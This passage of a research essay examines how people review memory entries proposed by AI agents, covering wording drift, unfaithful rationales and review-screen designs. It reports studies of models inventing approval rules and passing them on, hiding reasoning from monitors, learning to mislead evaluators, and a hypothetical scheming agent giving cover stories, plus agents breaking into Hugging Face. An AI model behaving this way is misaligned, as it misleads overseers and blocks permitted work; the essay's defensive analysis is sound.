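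The analogy with the other experiments is strongest here. Like the lay people judging moles, the developer depends on the system to interpret evidence they can't easily interpret alone. Having watched the agent work would help the developer more here than knowing a lot about software.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives a model strict instructions for writing lessons of this kind. The model must trust the recorded result of a run over the agent's own claims about it. It must treat a graded failure as strong evidence but draw no conclusions from a timeout or an error. Each lesson must describe the situation in which it applies, and the model may decide that a run produced no lesson worth saving.

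The instructions depend on something having graded the run, which ordinary development work may not provide. A rationale can still describe what the agent changed and what happened after each change. "This fixed the build today" leaves out that the agent updated the library before testing whether clearing the cache was enough. Knowing this would give the developer a reason to doubt the lesson.

### Why a faulty memory can keep costing

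A wrong answer that the user acts on may do its damage once. A faulty memory can do damage every time the agent uses it, until somebody corrects or removes it. Suppose the agent would use the memory *n* times if nobody intervened, and that after each use there is a chance *s* that someone notices the fault and removes the memory. The expected number of harmful uses is then

$\dfrac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$

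An agent might use a harmful memory 50 times if the user never removed it. If the memory makes the agent reply in the wrong language, the user will probably notice soon. With a 50% chance of removal after each use, the expected number of harmful uses is about 2. A memory that makes the agent skip integration tests is much harder to notice, and with a 5% chance of removal after each use, the expected number is about 18.

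Rejecting a sound memory can also cause repeated problems, but the user sees that the agent has forgotten and can ask it to save the instruction. If one reminder is enough, and having to give it is as bad as one harmful use of a faulty memory, then storing the faulty testing memory is about 18 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. In the invented example, the screen that raised approvals of both sound and faulty proposals (case B) was better than case A only if storing a faulty memory was less than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Even a few unnoticed uses of a faulty memory would therefore outweigh the benefit of making reviewers more willing to approve.

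A note may also do more harm in a later task than in the one it came from. In *The Memory Trap*, the note comes from a task where asking for confirmation was a minor nuisance, but the agent later reads it when failing to ask could do serious harm. A reviewer who judges the note by the current task would underestimate the harm it could do.

A faulty memory may also affect people who never saw the proposal. GitHub loads recent memories for a code repository when an agent starts a new session, and its automated code review uses them too. If an inexperienced developer updates a version number in only one of the required places, the review can use a memory to point out the others. GitHub describes this as passing knowledge from experienced team members to newer ones. A faulty memory that got past the agent's own checks could reach newer team members in the same way, and they may know too little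 about the project to question it.

Memories can also move between projects. MemoSync turns a memory into a general principle, rewrites it for the new project, and shows the user all three versions before saving anything. Without such a step, people may not look closely. Ten of the 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed typically copied their context documents into a new project with little revision, which would have carried over any faults they had missed.

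## When the agent's wording replaces the original

The agent rewords a user's remark when it writes a memory entry, and may reword the entry in a summary for the reviewer. The meaning can change at either step.

A summary can match the entry or the conversation without matching both. Suppose the summary of the entry about integration tests were "The agent will remember that you prefer to skip integration tests". A reviewer who approved it would know what was being stored, but the entry would still misstate what the developer typed. Now suppose the agent summarized the conversation instead of the entry and wrote "You skipped the integration tests because staging was down". The developer would have every reason to approve this true statement, and a careful reviewer would find that it matched the conversation, yet the store would still receive "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying".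 Agno's propose mode leaves room for this mismatch because the agent writes the stored text only after the user agrees.

### How the wording changes

The table shows five changes that can happen between source and entry, with invented examples.

| Change | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A single request becomes a standing preference | "skip the integration tests this once, staging is down" | "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying" |
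| A guess becomes a fact | "maybe the proxy is causing the timeouts" | "The proxy causes the timeouts" |
| A condition or date disappears | "use the old login page until the March migration" | "Use the old login page" |
| A speaker disappears | A customer's email: "you always refund late orders" | "The company always refunds late orders" |
| A description becomes an instruction | "we released on Thursdays last year" | "Release on Thursdays" |

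Each entry closely follows its source's wording but applies more widely or sounds more certain. A reviewer who checks only whether the entry sounds familiar will probably think it does.

Language models make similar changes when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. One trial had found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

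The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in a model's summary as in the original abstract. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in summaries by expert human writers (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

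Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, a question that matters more for memory than for science. "User prefers" is an unquantified claim in the present tense, and an agent has to generalize for its notes to help in new situations. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and an agent concludes that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. That entry is broader than any one correction, but the three together support it well. A memory is faulty when it is broader than its source can support, so counting broad wording alone would overstate the problem.

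Newer models still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from AI-written research reports, collected evidence for and against each one from the documents cited, and had a model score the overstatement from 1 to 5. In every dataset, at least 22% of each of the seven systems' conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers call material. The figure was 25–27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's good result in the earlier study evidently doesn't carry over to every task. These figures are not estimates for memory entries, because drawing a conclusion from many documents probably leads to more overstatement than rewording one remark.

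A model may overstate something it can judge correctly when asked directly. In Zyskind (2026), *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 open research questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. When Zyskind assembled the answers from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, 95% said so plainly. This suggests that separately comparing each memory entry with its source excerpt might catch errors the same model made while writing, although the study did not test memory.

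### Lost speakers and invented rules

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether agents keep track of who made a claim when they write it into memory. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim. In the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as a tool's output or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

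When the user had not made the claim, the models left it out 74% of the time. They stored it with its proper status in 8.2% of cases, and in the other 17.8% they gave it authority it lacked, for example by recording it as the user's fact, decision or rule. A reviewer would see only the stored claims, and about two-thirds of those had more authority than their source gave them. The researchers designed the cases to provoke this error and used another model to classify the results, so the proportion in ordinary use could be much lower.

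Zhan and colleagues also gave models memories without their sources, and a task that allowed them to act on a claim only if the user had made it. The models acted in 50.3% of the cases where this was forbidden and 49.4% of those where it was allowed. The stored text was the same in both, so they could hardly have done better. A reviewer shown only the entry has the same difficulty unless they already know who made the claim.

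When the models had to store the claim, they gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. When they were also told to preserve who said it, any uncertainty, and whether the user had endorsed it, this fell to 9.9%, and they still stored almost as many claims.

Errors were rarer in Chu (2026), *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, which did not plant a misleading claim in every history. Chu studied "handoff summaries", the notes an agent writes for itself when it runs out of room for the full history of a task. Because the agent reads and acts on them, they are closer to memory entries than to summaries for a reviewer. Two small open-weight models stated restrictions unsupported by the record in 1.2% and 2.4% of their notes, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because AI readers checked only the notes that a simple filter had flagged.

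One of the notes contained an instruction to request approval before publishing a draft on an internal wiki, although the task allowed the agent to publish without asking. In Chu's development tasks, most invented restrictions appeared after the agent had reasoned that an ordinary action needed approval, and the notes passed this guess to its successor as a rule. The system prompt contributed with the vague statement "Some actions need approval." Replacing this with a sentence about where approval requirements come from cut the share of notes with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

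Memory systems probably leave information out more often than they invent it. In tests reported in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), the most reliable method omitted something in about 8% of memory updates but stored distorted or unsupported content in fewer than 0.2%, as judged by a model. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that the memory systems Mem0 and MemU wrote fewer and less informative entries as conversations grew longer. Reviewers can't reject an entry that the agent never proposed. But an omission within an entry can make it false, as dropping "this once" does.

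### An entry about what "the user WANTS"

*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) quotes an entry that combines several of these changes. In the experiments, one language model wrote texts such as film reviews, and another scored them against criteria the writer could not see. The writer received the score and comments, then saved notes for future tasks. One set of criteria rewarded broken grammar and invented words. After a review scored 0 out of 10, the writer saved a note that included the sentence "If this rubric exists in memory, the user WANTS this style."

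The "user" was the scoring model applying criteria that Gallego had supplied, and no person had expressed such a wish. The system prompt partly explains the wording, because it described the comments as "feedback from the user" and instructed the agent to aim to generalize. The note turned a low score into a statement about what someone wanted, then into an instruction not to write traditional reviews. Its condition is also circular, because saving the note puts the rubric in memory, so the agent will find the condition satisfied whenever it reads the note.

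The notes improved the scores. In one case the score rose from 0 to 9.2 after the agent applied what it had stored, and in a sequence of 12 mixed tasks the model averaged 0.78 out of 1 with feedback and memory and 0.52 without them. The generalization worked because the later tasks used the same criteria, but a person who disliked one review might want something different next time. The agent could have kept the useful information without claiming to know what anyone wanted by writing an entry such as "A conventional film review scored 0/10 under these criteria."

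A reviewer cannot always reconstruct the original comment from the rule. In an example from Gallego, the comment was that a response was too verbose and neglected photography. The rule the model derived from it recommends "synesthetic descriptions", which blend the senses, but omits the complaint about length. A reviewer who saw only the rule could not tell that the comment had asked for something shorter.

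### Why repeated observations may not be independent

An agent can also make an entry look well supported by saying how often something came up. "Five agents found that the cache causes this failure" sounds like five pieces of evidence. But *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) points out that the agents may have copied the same outdated note, followed the same prompt or misread the same tool's output.

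The difference can be large. Suppose an agent is *r* times as likely to report the cache as the cause if it is the cause than if it isn't. After *k* independent reports,

$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r^k$

If each independent report multiplies the odds by *r* = 3, five reports multiply them by 243. If four of the agents copied the fifth, the odds rise only by a factor of 3, but the phrase "five agents found" fits both cases. Repetition by a single agent is also weak evidence if an earlier memory caused it, as when an agent keeps skipping integration tests because it has stored the entry about them.

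Qi and colleagues built a system that groups observations by their common origins before deciding whether to store a claim, reject it or send it to a person. In artificial tests, 59.7% of the memories stored based on raw repetition were false, compared with 4.0% of those stored by their system. But they designed the tests around the kinds of dependence the system looks for, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work in real use.

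Two human reviewers independently labeled 133 candidate memories from the records of two coding agents, and the researchers resolved disagreements by going back to the evidence. They judged none of the candidates safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. The rejected candidates included all 11 that an automatic verification step had passed. The supposed verification was often routine test output, a file listing, a failed edit or the agent's own account of its debugging.

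Agents' proposals may be faulty less often than this result suggests, because the researchers chose the 133 candidates for being suspicious, borderline or important to the system's apparent success, and set a strict standard for automatic storage. In a separate set of 120 candidates from their own project, more than half were valid. Before discussion, the reviewers agreed on only 78 of the 133 labels, mostly because they differed over whether to reject a doubtful candidate or send it for further review. Even people with access to the evidence may struggle to agree on what to do with an agent's lesson.

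### Approving the exact text

When what the reviewer reads differs from the entry, the remedy is a principle from digital signatures that what you see must be what you sign. To sign a file, software computes a short fingerprint of its contents, called a hash, and signs the hash with the signer's secret key. If anyone later changes a single character of the file, the hash no longer matches and the signature fails. But the signer sees only what the screen displays. If the screen showed a different document or hid part of the file, the signature would be valid for something the signer never read.

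For memory, this means the reviewer approves the full entry in the form the model will receive. The display should include the entry's scope and any text that normal formatting would hide, such as a comment in a web page's code. After approval, the program should save that text directly instead of asking the agent to write it again. It can also store a hash of the text with the approval. If the entry later doesn't match the hash, the program can treat it as a new proposal and stop the agent from using it until somebody approves the new wording.

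Fresh approval matters because agents often rewrite their memories to shorten or combine them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarizing can distort a user's preference and make it stronger. In Du's example of the opposite danger, an instruction never to call the live database directly survives one round of compression but disappears by the third. These are only illustrations, but experiments have also found that repeated rewriting does harm.

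Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without memory. The model updated a set of notes one puzzle at a time, with the correct solutions available throughout. Using those notes, it failed on 46% of the same puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all the solutions together.

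| What the model could do | Accuracy on puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records instead of notes | 76.6% |

When only rewriting was forbidden, accuracy rose by about 21 points. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but when the model could only add notes, hiding the earlier ones from it helped almost as much (20 points). They also found that notes could lose the conditions under which a lesson applied, as the entry about integration tests did. Lessons about puzzles differ from facts about a user, and the study did not involve human approval. Still, the model had correct solutions throughout, so a correct source does not guarantee a correct rewrite.

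Requiring approval for every rewrite would create more requests, and busy reviewers might start approving them without reading. A system could avoid many of these requests by letting the agent add and delete entries but not rewrite them. It could also exempt changes that a program can prove harmless, such as removing an extra space. It should not exempt a change just because a model judges that the meaning is the same, since the reviewer needs to check that judgment.

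A valid signature shows what a person agreed to, not whether it is true. Similarly, approving the exact text of a memory entry doesn't establish that the entry matches its source. The reviewer can check that only if the display includes the source.

### What summaries are good for

Summaries save little reading when entries are short. The summary "Saved a testing preference" is four words long, and the entry it describes is eight. Summaries would be more useful for the notes in Gallego's experiments, which could run to several numbered sections with percentages and lists of things to avoid. A reviewer with ten such notes could use summaries to decide which to read first.

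They can also make technical entries easier to understand. Suppose an agent proposes "CI: pin Node 20; 22 breaks native builds on arm64". A project manager may not be able to judge that line but could understand "Automated builds will stay on version 20 of Node, because version 22 fails on some machines". The manager might then remember that the team plans to replace those machines next month and ask for an end date. Without the summary, the manager would probably have approved the entry unread or left it for someone else.

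A summary can even reveal a fault that is hard to see in the entry. The entry "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying" sounds like a harmless habit. A developer is more likely to object to the summary "From now on, the agent may release changes without running the integration tests," which describes what the entry would do. For this to work, the summary has to come from the entry's exact text and appear beside it, so that the reviewer can compare the two. If an entry is too long for anyone to read, the agent should split it into shorter entries that the reviewer can approve separately.

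## Whether the stated reason is the agent's real reason

A reviewer who can see the exact entry and its source can compare the entry with what the user said. A rationale adds a claim about why the agent proposed the entry, which is much harder to check.

### True, sufficient and faithful

A rationale is true if what it says is correct. It is sufficient if its being true would give an informed reviewer enough reason to approve the entry. It is faithful if it matches what actually led the agent to propose the entry. Each property can hold without the other two, as shown by these invented rationales for the entry "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying."

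| Rationale | What happened | True | Sufficient | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You asked me to skip them today" | The developer did ask, but the agent made the proposal because its instructions require a new note every session | Yes | No | No |
| "You told me you never run them before a deployment" | The developer said no such thing, and the agent made up the reason after choosing the entry | No | Yes | No |
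| "The log shows you skipped them last time" | The agent misread the log, and the misreading led it to propose the entry | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer can check a rationale's truth on the screen if the source excerpt is there. To check its sufficiency, the reviewer mostly has to read it beside the entry and consider whether a narrower entry would fit the same reason. Faithfulness is harder to check because it concerns what caused the proposal. The screen shows only what the agent did, but to know whether the developer's request led to the proposal, the reviewer would also have to know what the agent would have done without the request.

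It often doesn't matter whether the stated reason is the agent's real one. If a user did say "always use metric units", the entry is sound even if the agent proposed it only to meet a quota. The real reason matters more when the reviewer can't check the rest of the proposal, as with "This fixed the build today", because an explanation that leaves out what influenced the agent may also leave out a reason to doubt the entry.

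### How often models leave out what influenced them

Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, summarizes the early results. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted or reworded the reasoning and found that models could still reach the right answer, so the answer did not always depend on the written reasoning. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

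*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may choose an answer first and justify it afterward. It may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. The wording may also carry hidden content that an ordinary reader can't see. Each calls for a different test. A rationale for a memory seems most likely to be unfaithful in the first way, since the agent may write it after choosing the entry.

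Young's own study separates the chain of thought from the answer a user sees. It tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of these responses |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.4% |
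| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. The share mentioned only in the chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied by hint. Models usually mentioned the professor in their visible answers, but when the hint was an earlier answer, 72.2% of responses mentioned it only in the chain of thought. An agent influenced by an old memory entry might likewise propose a similar one and cite only today's conversation.

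These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, some of them as common as "source" and "pattern", and counted every response that matched the hint, including any in which the model would have made the same mistake without it. A short answer that omits the hint doesn't necessarily give a false reason. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of 12 open-weight models, used another model as the judge. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that faithfulness in that study ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can change such figures by up to 30 percentage points.

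Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favorable result by asking a different question. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make yes-or-no judgments about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and explain each one. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. With *A* for the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

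$\dfrac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$

which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, net of any new mistakes. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did contain information about how the models decided.

Much of that information did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family).

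Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Someone who read only the first explanation would have found nothing wrong with it. But the misleading explanations generally seemed to come from difficulty describing how the model used relevant facts, such as a person's education, rather than from attempts to hide bias. The study covered only situations where the models had no obvious incentive to misreport.

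A team could run a similar test on memory proposals. If the rationale is "You said 'from now on'", the team can delete those words from the conversation and see whether the agent still proposes the entry. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one run isn't enough. If the agent proposed the entry in 9 of 10 runs with the phrase and in 8 of 10 without it, the phrase probably made little difference.

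Reading the agent's chain of thought may not reveal its real reason either. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) estimate that GPT-5.5, without any written reasoning, can complete tasks that take a person just over three minutes about half the time. Deciding whether to save a one-line note is probably a smaller task, so an agent could make the decision without writing anything about it, though the estimate doesn't show how often agents do so. Developers also don't publish enough to show how much their newest models' reasoning can be trusted. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and OpenAI report some measures of faithfulness, but no leading developer reports tests for all three kinds of failure.

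### An experiment with false explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how false reasons affect readers. In a preregistered online experiment, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the feedback was wrong, which participants learned only at the end. Of the participants, 289 saw only the label, and the other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

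Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (*p* = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 (*p* = 0.0001). Most of the effect therefore came from the label. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no less susceptible, and they believed false headlines with deceptive explanations slightly more.

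The claim in the title of Danry and colleagues' paper, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, is weaker than it sounds. They had not preregistered this comparison, which measured how far each rating moved. If people's first ratings already leaned toward the correct answer, honest feedback would mostly have confirmed those ratings and had less room to move them.

The researchers also classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would establish the label, and invalid if the label could be wrong even if the explanation was true. This is close to the difference between a sufficient rationale and an insufficient one. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones (*p* = 0.02). If about half the explanations were invalid, as the researchers intended, a valid one added roughly 0.5 points to the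 effect of the label alone, and an invalid one about 0.15. So people may partly discount a reason that doesn't support its conclusion. This is encouraging because a reviewer can judge sufficiency from the screen.

For true headlines, however, invalid explanations gave no such protection. The estimate pointed towards more harm, though it was not significant (*p* = 0.13). With only 28 headlines, a few unusual ones could have affected either result. Statements can also be mislabeled as true or false. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), included trivia questions, and its examples label as deceptive the true explanation that an aircraft's black box is painted bright orange. The published results cover only the headlines.

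"Deceptive" here describes the text rather than the model's intent. GPT-3 wrote false explanations because the researchers prompted it to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because" about true headlines. The experiment shows that false reasons can mislead people, but not whether an agent would give them for its own purposes.

### If an agent had a hidden purpose

Researchers call it scheming when an AI system hides aims its developers did not mean it to have. A scheming agent could propose a memory that serves its hidden aim and give a different, acceptable reason for it. That reason might be true, and even sufficient by the reviewer's ordinary standards, but omit the agent's real purpose.

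A rationale would then be weakest as evidence in the most serious cases, where the agent has a hidden purpose. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals contain ordinary errors, and the stated reason is visibly inadequate for 10 of those 20 and for 8 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 82 proposals with adequate reasons, 10 are faulty, so seeing an adequate reason lowers the chance of an ordinary error from 20% to about 12%. It doesn't lower the chance of a hidden purpose, because an agent with one would take care to give an adequate reason every time.

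One reply is that if the program keeps each rationale with its entry, as GitHub's memories for Copilot do, somebody can later compare the two with the agent's behavior. If an agent said it needed a note for formatting reports, then repeatedly relied on it when deciding which files to delete, that would be grounds for an investigation. This works best with specific rationales, because later behavior can hardly contradict a vague one such as "Remembering this will save you time."

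Somebody also has to look at the record. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

The other reply is that ordinary error is a much more common problem today than scheming. Agents drop qualifiers, confuse speakers and misread logs without any hidden purpose, and these errors will usually explain a mismatch between a rationale and later behavior. A reviewer who treated every mismatch as a sign of scheming would nearly always be wrong. Even so, the rare cases of scheming could matter most if they did enough harm.

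There is some evidence for part of this concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, which it sometimes did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is good news unless the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, in which case some of the drop could reflect reasoning that reveals less. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

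No one seems to have documented an agent that, without being told to, proposed a memory for a hidden purpose and gave the reviewer a cover story, so this remains conjecture. The omissions Young observed don't show intent, and Young suggests they are a by-product of training.

### When approval becomes a reward

Training could make an agent's rationales less trustworthy even if the agent isn't scheming. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that people approve of. If they also rewarded approved memories, the agent would get the same reward for a faulty entry that the reviewer accepted as for a sound one. Training would then favor whatever raised approvals, whether better entries or more persuasive rationales.

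Suppose cases B and C in the invented example of 100 proposals had differed only in their rationales. Case B had 89 approvals, including 13 faulty entries, while case C had 76, including 4 faulty entries. A reward for approvals would favor the rationales in case B, even though more of its approved entries were faulty.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training language models on a reward modeled on human judgments could make them better at persuading evaluators even when the models were wrong. It is unclear whether any developer trains on approvals of memories. But a product team can select for persuasiveness without training, and without intending to, if it tries several prompts for writing rationales and keeps the one with the highest approval rate. The higher rate would look like an improvement. The team could avoid this by scoring each prompt on memories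 that people had already labeled as sound or faulty.

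## Ways of presenting a proposal that protect independent judgment

A reviewer judges a proposed memory independently when they form a view from the entry and its source before seeing the agent's argument. That judgment can still be wrong, since reviewers can misread the text on their own. It is also never fully independent of the agent, which wrote the entry. In the experiment with news headlines, most of the change in belief came from the system's true-or-false label, not from its reasons. Withholding the agent's rationale therefore removes only part of the agent's influence.

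Researchers have tried several alternatives to showing an AI system's answer and its reasons together. None of the experiments described here involved approving memories, so the examples below apply their methods in a way that hasn't been tested. In each example, the agent proposes the memory "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying", based on the developer's message "skip the integration tests this once, staging is down".

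### The exact entry without a rationale

The simplest approval screen shows the full text that the program will store, with buttons to approve, edit or discard it. For example, a developer would read that they prefer to skip integration tests and decide whether that is true, without also seeing an accurate but irrelevant remark about today's request.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and all of them could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. The others also read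 an explanation of either the verdict or the system's certainty.

| Shown with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 1.03 |

The $d'$ values come from the group averages in the first two columns. The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who had them opened less of the evidence. Opening less did no visible harm here, perhaps because the explanations summarized the evidence. The agent's rationale about integration tests doesn't summarize the evidence, so a developer who read only the rationale would miss the words "this once".

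Participants who saw only the verdict and certainty rated this text less helpful (3.32 out of 5) than those who saw either of the two kinds of explanation (3.88 and 3.80). The experiment also doesn't show how well people judge an entry on its own, because every group had access to the evidence.

The wording of the question may also affect independent judgment. When Warren and colleagues asked people in a pilot whether each claim was true, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI system. The researchers wanted reactions to the system, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction, and added a time limit. For memory approval, the goal is to get the developer's own judgment. Asking "Do you want to skip integration tests before every deployment?" may focus the developer on what they want, rather than on responding to the agent, as "Save this memory?" does.

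### The entry beside its source

On this screen, the developer's whole message appears directly under the entry, with its date, so that the two are easy to compare.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on sources. In its preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system gave wrong answers to half of the questions. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Like most memory reviewers, participants did not learn afterwards whether they had been right.

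Without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, so a reviewer who sees no rationale might reject more sound proposals. But as summarized in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations also tended to increase agreement with wrong answers, while sources helped people resist wrong answers.

It is less clear how the links helped, since Warren and colleagues report that people in this experiment opened them only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the linked sites' credibility may have mattered more than their content. Credibility could explain greater confidence in right answers, but it is hard to see why a credible link would make a wrong answer less believable to someone who never opened it. The people who did open the links may account for much of the benefit.

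In Warren and colleagues' own study, where the documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The studies used different tasks, so where the documents opened may not explain the whole gap. Still, a memory excerpt is usually short enough to display without requiring a click.

Kim and colleagues also observed people using ChatGPT. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked a source. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

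Contradictions gave people another reason for doubt. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. A faulty memory usually doesn't contradict itself either, but it may contradict its source, and a reviewer can notice this only if they can see both.

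More detail about sources is not always better. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. In an ordinary interface, clicking part of a chatbot's answer brought up the exact passage from the paper. A second interface, PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into separate claims, matched them, and showed red cards for relevant claims that the answer had left out.

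People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they did not edit its drafts detectably more. The final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, on a scale where 1 means no edits. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05). Over half mentioned a lack of time, and some found the display cluttered.

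The edit score doesn't measure whether people caught errors, because someone who checked a sentence and found it correct would leave it alone. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change. Both interfaces showed sources, so the study provides evidence about elaborate displays, not about whether a plain excerpt works.

A memory screen could use the idea behind the red cards by marking what the entry omits, in this case "this once" and "staging is down". But every paraphrase leaves something out, so a person or program would have to decide which omissions matter. If the model that wrote the entry did this, it might miss the same qualifiers it had already dropped.

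### Judgment first, reasons afterwards or on request

The developer first sees the entry and the message, and chooses to approve, edit or discard the entry. The screen then shows the agent's rationale, "You asked me to skip them today, and remembering this will save you time", and the developer can change the decision. In a lighter version, the rationale stays behind a link labeled "Why did the agent propose this?"

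In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach by showing participants photographs of meals and asking which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing because they aim to make people think before they accept an answer.

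| Choice of ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |

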